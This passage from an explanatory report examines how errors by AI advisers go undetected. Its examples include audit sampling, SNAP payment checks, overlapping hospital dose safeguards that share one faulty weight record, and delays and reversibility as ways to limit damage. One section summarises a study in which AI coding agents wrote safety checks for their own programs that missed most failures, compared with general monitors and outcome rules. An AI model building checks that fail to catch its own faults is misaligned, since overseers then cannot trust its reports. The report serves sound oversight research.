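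A hospital can reduce the work by auditing dangerous cases more heavily. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 unflagged answers concern drugs with a high risk of serious harm. It audits half of these and one in 50 of the rest, for 440 audits in total. To estimate the total number of errors, it multiplies the errors found by two in the high-risk group and by 50 in the other. If it finds one high-risk error and two others, it estimates totals of two and 100. If a high-risk error does 100 times as much damage, those two errors do twice as much harm as the other 100. A raw count of three errors would not show this difference, though estimates based on so few errors are rough.

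Auditors also need evidence that the original check did not have. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, states draw a random sample of households every month. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes how state auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. An auditor who only reread the file could check the arithmetic but would not learn about a job the household had never mentioned.

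### Errors that leave no trace

The same simulation shows how much this matters for flagging. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start at or above that threshold, and staff check everything an AI flags in the case files.

| Design | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file | 19 |
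| AI flags all errors visible in the file | 21 |
| AI also has the information needed to detect unreported income | 27 |
| AI flags 80% of visible errors, and staff review unflagged cases too | 26 |

Perfect flagging helps only two more jurisdictions, while access to more information helps eight. The 26 in the last row depends on the generous assumption that an ordinary ten-minute check has a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part of the case it covers, including income that nobody reported. Reviewers who see only the same file will probably correct such errors less often.

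A checker that relies on the file can catch a smaller share of errors as the adviser improves. Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors, 60 of which leave a trace in the file, and the checker flags 80% of those, or 48. A new version cuts the errors that leave a trace from 60 to six but still makes the other 40, because it reads the same files. The checker now flags about five of the 46 errors, and even a perfect checker would flag only six.

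A second AI model from another company would not help if it read the same file. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as the leaderboard comparisons showed, but here even a checker with completely different weaknesses would lack the evidence to find the error. Checkers can be independent in their method, their training data, or the evidence they examine, and which of these matters depends on the error. For example, using several separately written kernels protects against a bug in Lean's kernel, but they will all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

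Li and Hai tested two checkers that use very different methods, a DeepSeek judge and a set of solver tests. Of 108 detectable faults, both caught 62, the judge alone caught 43, and the tests alone caught one, so the tests added almost nothing to the catch rate. They were useful because a failed test proves that something is wrong, provided the list of what each number means is correct, whereas a judge's objection is an opinion that somebody has to investigate. Because the faults were planted and the judge missed only three, the experiment gives little evidence of how often both checkers would miss the same real error.

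### Checks that programs carry with them

AI agents increasingly write programs that run without supervision, and can write the programs' safety checks too. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well such checks work. Agents improved their programs until the programs scored highly on tasks such as playing arcade games, managing a simulated online service and compiling a daily report from several apps. The researchers then changed the environment and looked at the cases in which a program lost more than half its performance.

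The study compared the programs' own checks with a general monitor, which learned the normal range of recorded measurements from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run fell outside it. It also tried a simple outcome rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number. The figures are for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

| Task | Failures missed by own checks | Failures missed by outcome rule | Failures missed by general monitor | Monitor's alarms when the program still worked |
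|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (game) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The general monitor missed far fewer failures in three of the tasks, but it reacted to almost any change, including harmless ones. The outcome rule did nearly as well with far fewer needless alarms, but it could not work in AppWorld, where a program cannot observe whether its report is correct.

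In Seaquest, players rescue divers with a submarine. One program checked that its count of divers went up by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm even though rescues fell to zero.

Codex wrote better checks when told what they were for. When the instructions explained that only a failed check would call the agent back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed at least 84% in AppWorld. Checks also improved somewhat as the online-service programs improved, with the share of missed failures falling from 95% to 79% to 64% over three generations.

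The percentages are less precise than they look, because few independent programs had checks in most of the tasks, and five of the changes produced 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest. The failures came from changes in a program's surroundings, not from the occasional mistakes of an adviser working normally. An organisation could run the same kind of test on its own system by deliberately breaking something and recording whether the system's checks detect the fault.

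### Limiting the damage after a miss

Damage often depends on how long an error goes unnoticed. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs of failing Seaquest programs in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Without repairs, the programs achieved 35% of their normal results. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered the call to the agent for repairs, 81% with the general monitor, and 86% when the call came on the day of the change. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks added only one percentage point. A rule that raised an alarm when a day's successes halved did about as well as the general monitor.

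Tracking outcomes works less well when they take years to appear, as with a missed cancer. An organisation can then delay an action so that people have time to notice errors. Suppose an office holds every payment for two days, and recipients or accountants notice 30% of the wrong ones in that time. At an error rate of 1%, the office delays about 330 payments for each error it stops. At 0.1%, it delays about 3,300. Delay becomes harder to justify as the adviser improves, as does human review.

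Making actions reversible has less of this disadvantage, because most of the extra work arises only when somebody needs to reverse something. An agent that moves files to an archive instead of deleting them uses some storage, but nobody has to wait. The organisation can reserve delays and second approvals for actions it can't reverse, such as a payment abroad or an injection.

One reported error can also lead to others. If the same fault affected *m* answers and each has a probability *s* of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is

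1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If each faulty answer has a 2% chance of being detected, a fault that affects one answer will probably go unnoticed, while a fault that affects 100 has an 87% chance of being detected at least once. Repeated sampling can miss systematic errors, but they are the easiest to find and withdraw, because one report is enough to start a search for the rest. This process requires an easy way for people to report errors, and records that link each answer to its inputs, the version of the adviser and the people who acted on it.

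Mathematics already works somewhat like this. Three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 had to be retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena. None of the three came with Lean code. When Lean's developers fix a bug in the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version. A hospital cannot recall old advice so easily, since somebody may have to find each patient.

### Several safeguards on one prescription

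Suppose an AI adviser recommends doses for 10,000 prescriptions in a children's hospital, and 100 of the doses are wrong. The hospital uses three safeguards. A program compares each dose with the safe range for the child's weight and misses 30% of the errors. The adviser refers cases when its confidence is low, which misses 50% of the errors. A second model from another company checks every dose and misses 20% of the errors. A pharmacist corrects every error that any of the safeguards flags.

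Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%, so three errors should get past all three safeguards. But suppose ten of the errors occur because somebody entered a child's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, then appears to weigh 44 kilograms, and the adviser recommends 2.2 times the right dose. All three safeguards use the same record, so none of them flags the dose.

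| Safeguard | Wrong-weight errors missed (of 10) | Other errors missed (of 90) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Referral at low confidence | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Second model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All three together | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The miss rates are the same as before, but 11 errors escape instead of three. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently on the other 90 errors. Without knowing how their failures overlap, the hospital could conclude only that between zero and 20 errors escape.

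A nurse who weighs each child again before the first dose might catch eight of the ten wrong weights. This check would find only 8% of all errors, so it would look far worse than the other three checks, but it would cut the number of errors that escape from 11 to three. A third AI model that read the same record could prevent at most one of those 11.

If the hospital upgrades the adviser instead, and the new version makes 90% fewer of the other errors, total errors fall from 100 to 19. The three safeguards still miss about ten, because the new adviser also relies on the recorded weight. They now catch 47% of errors, down from 89%, although each works as it did before.

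Random audits could reveal the wrong weights, but only if auditors weigh the children, because the records alone would not show the errors. Weighing the children for 300 of the 10,000 prescriptions would give auditors about a 26% chance of finding at least one wrong weight.

The hospital could also measure the level of the drug in each child's blood after the first dose. If the test has a 20% chance of revealing each of the ten overdoses, independently of the others, it will reveal at least one of them 89% of the time. Staff who trace that overdose to a weight in pounds can search for other children whose weights came from the same scale or clinic, and correct their next doses. This is too late to prevent the first overdose, so if a single overdose of a drug can do lasting harm, the hospital needs to weigh the child before giving it.
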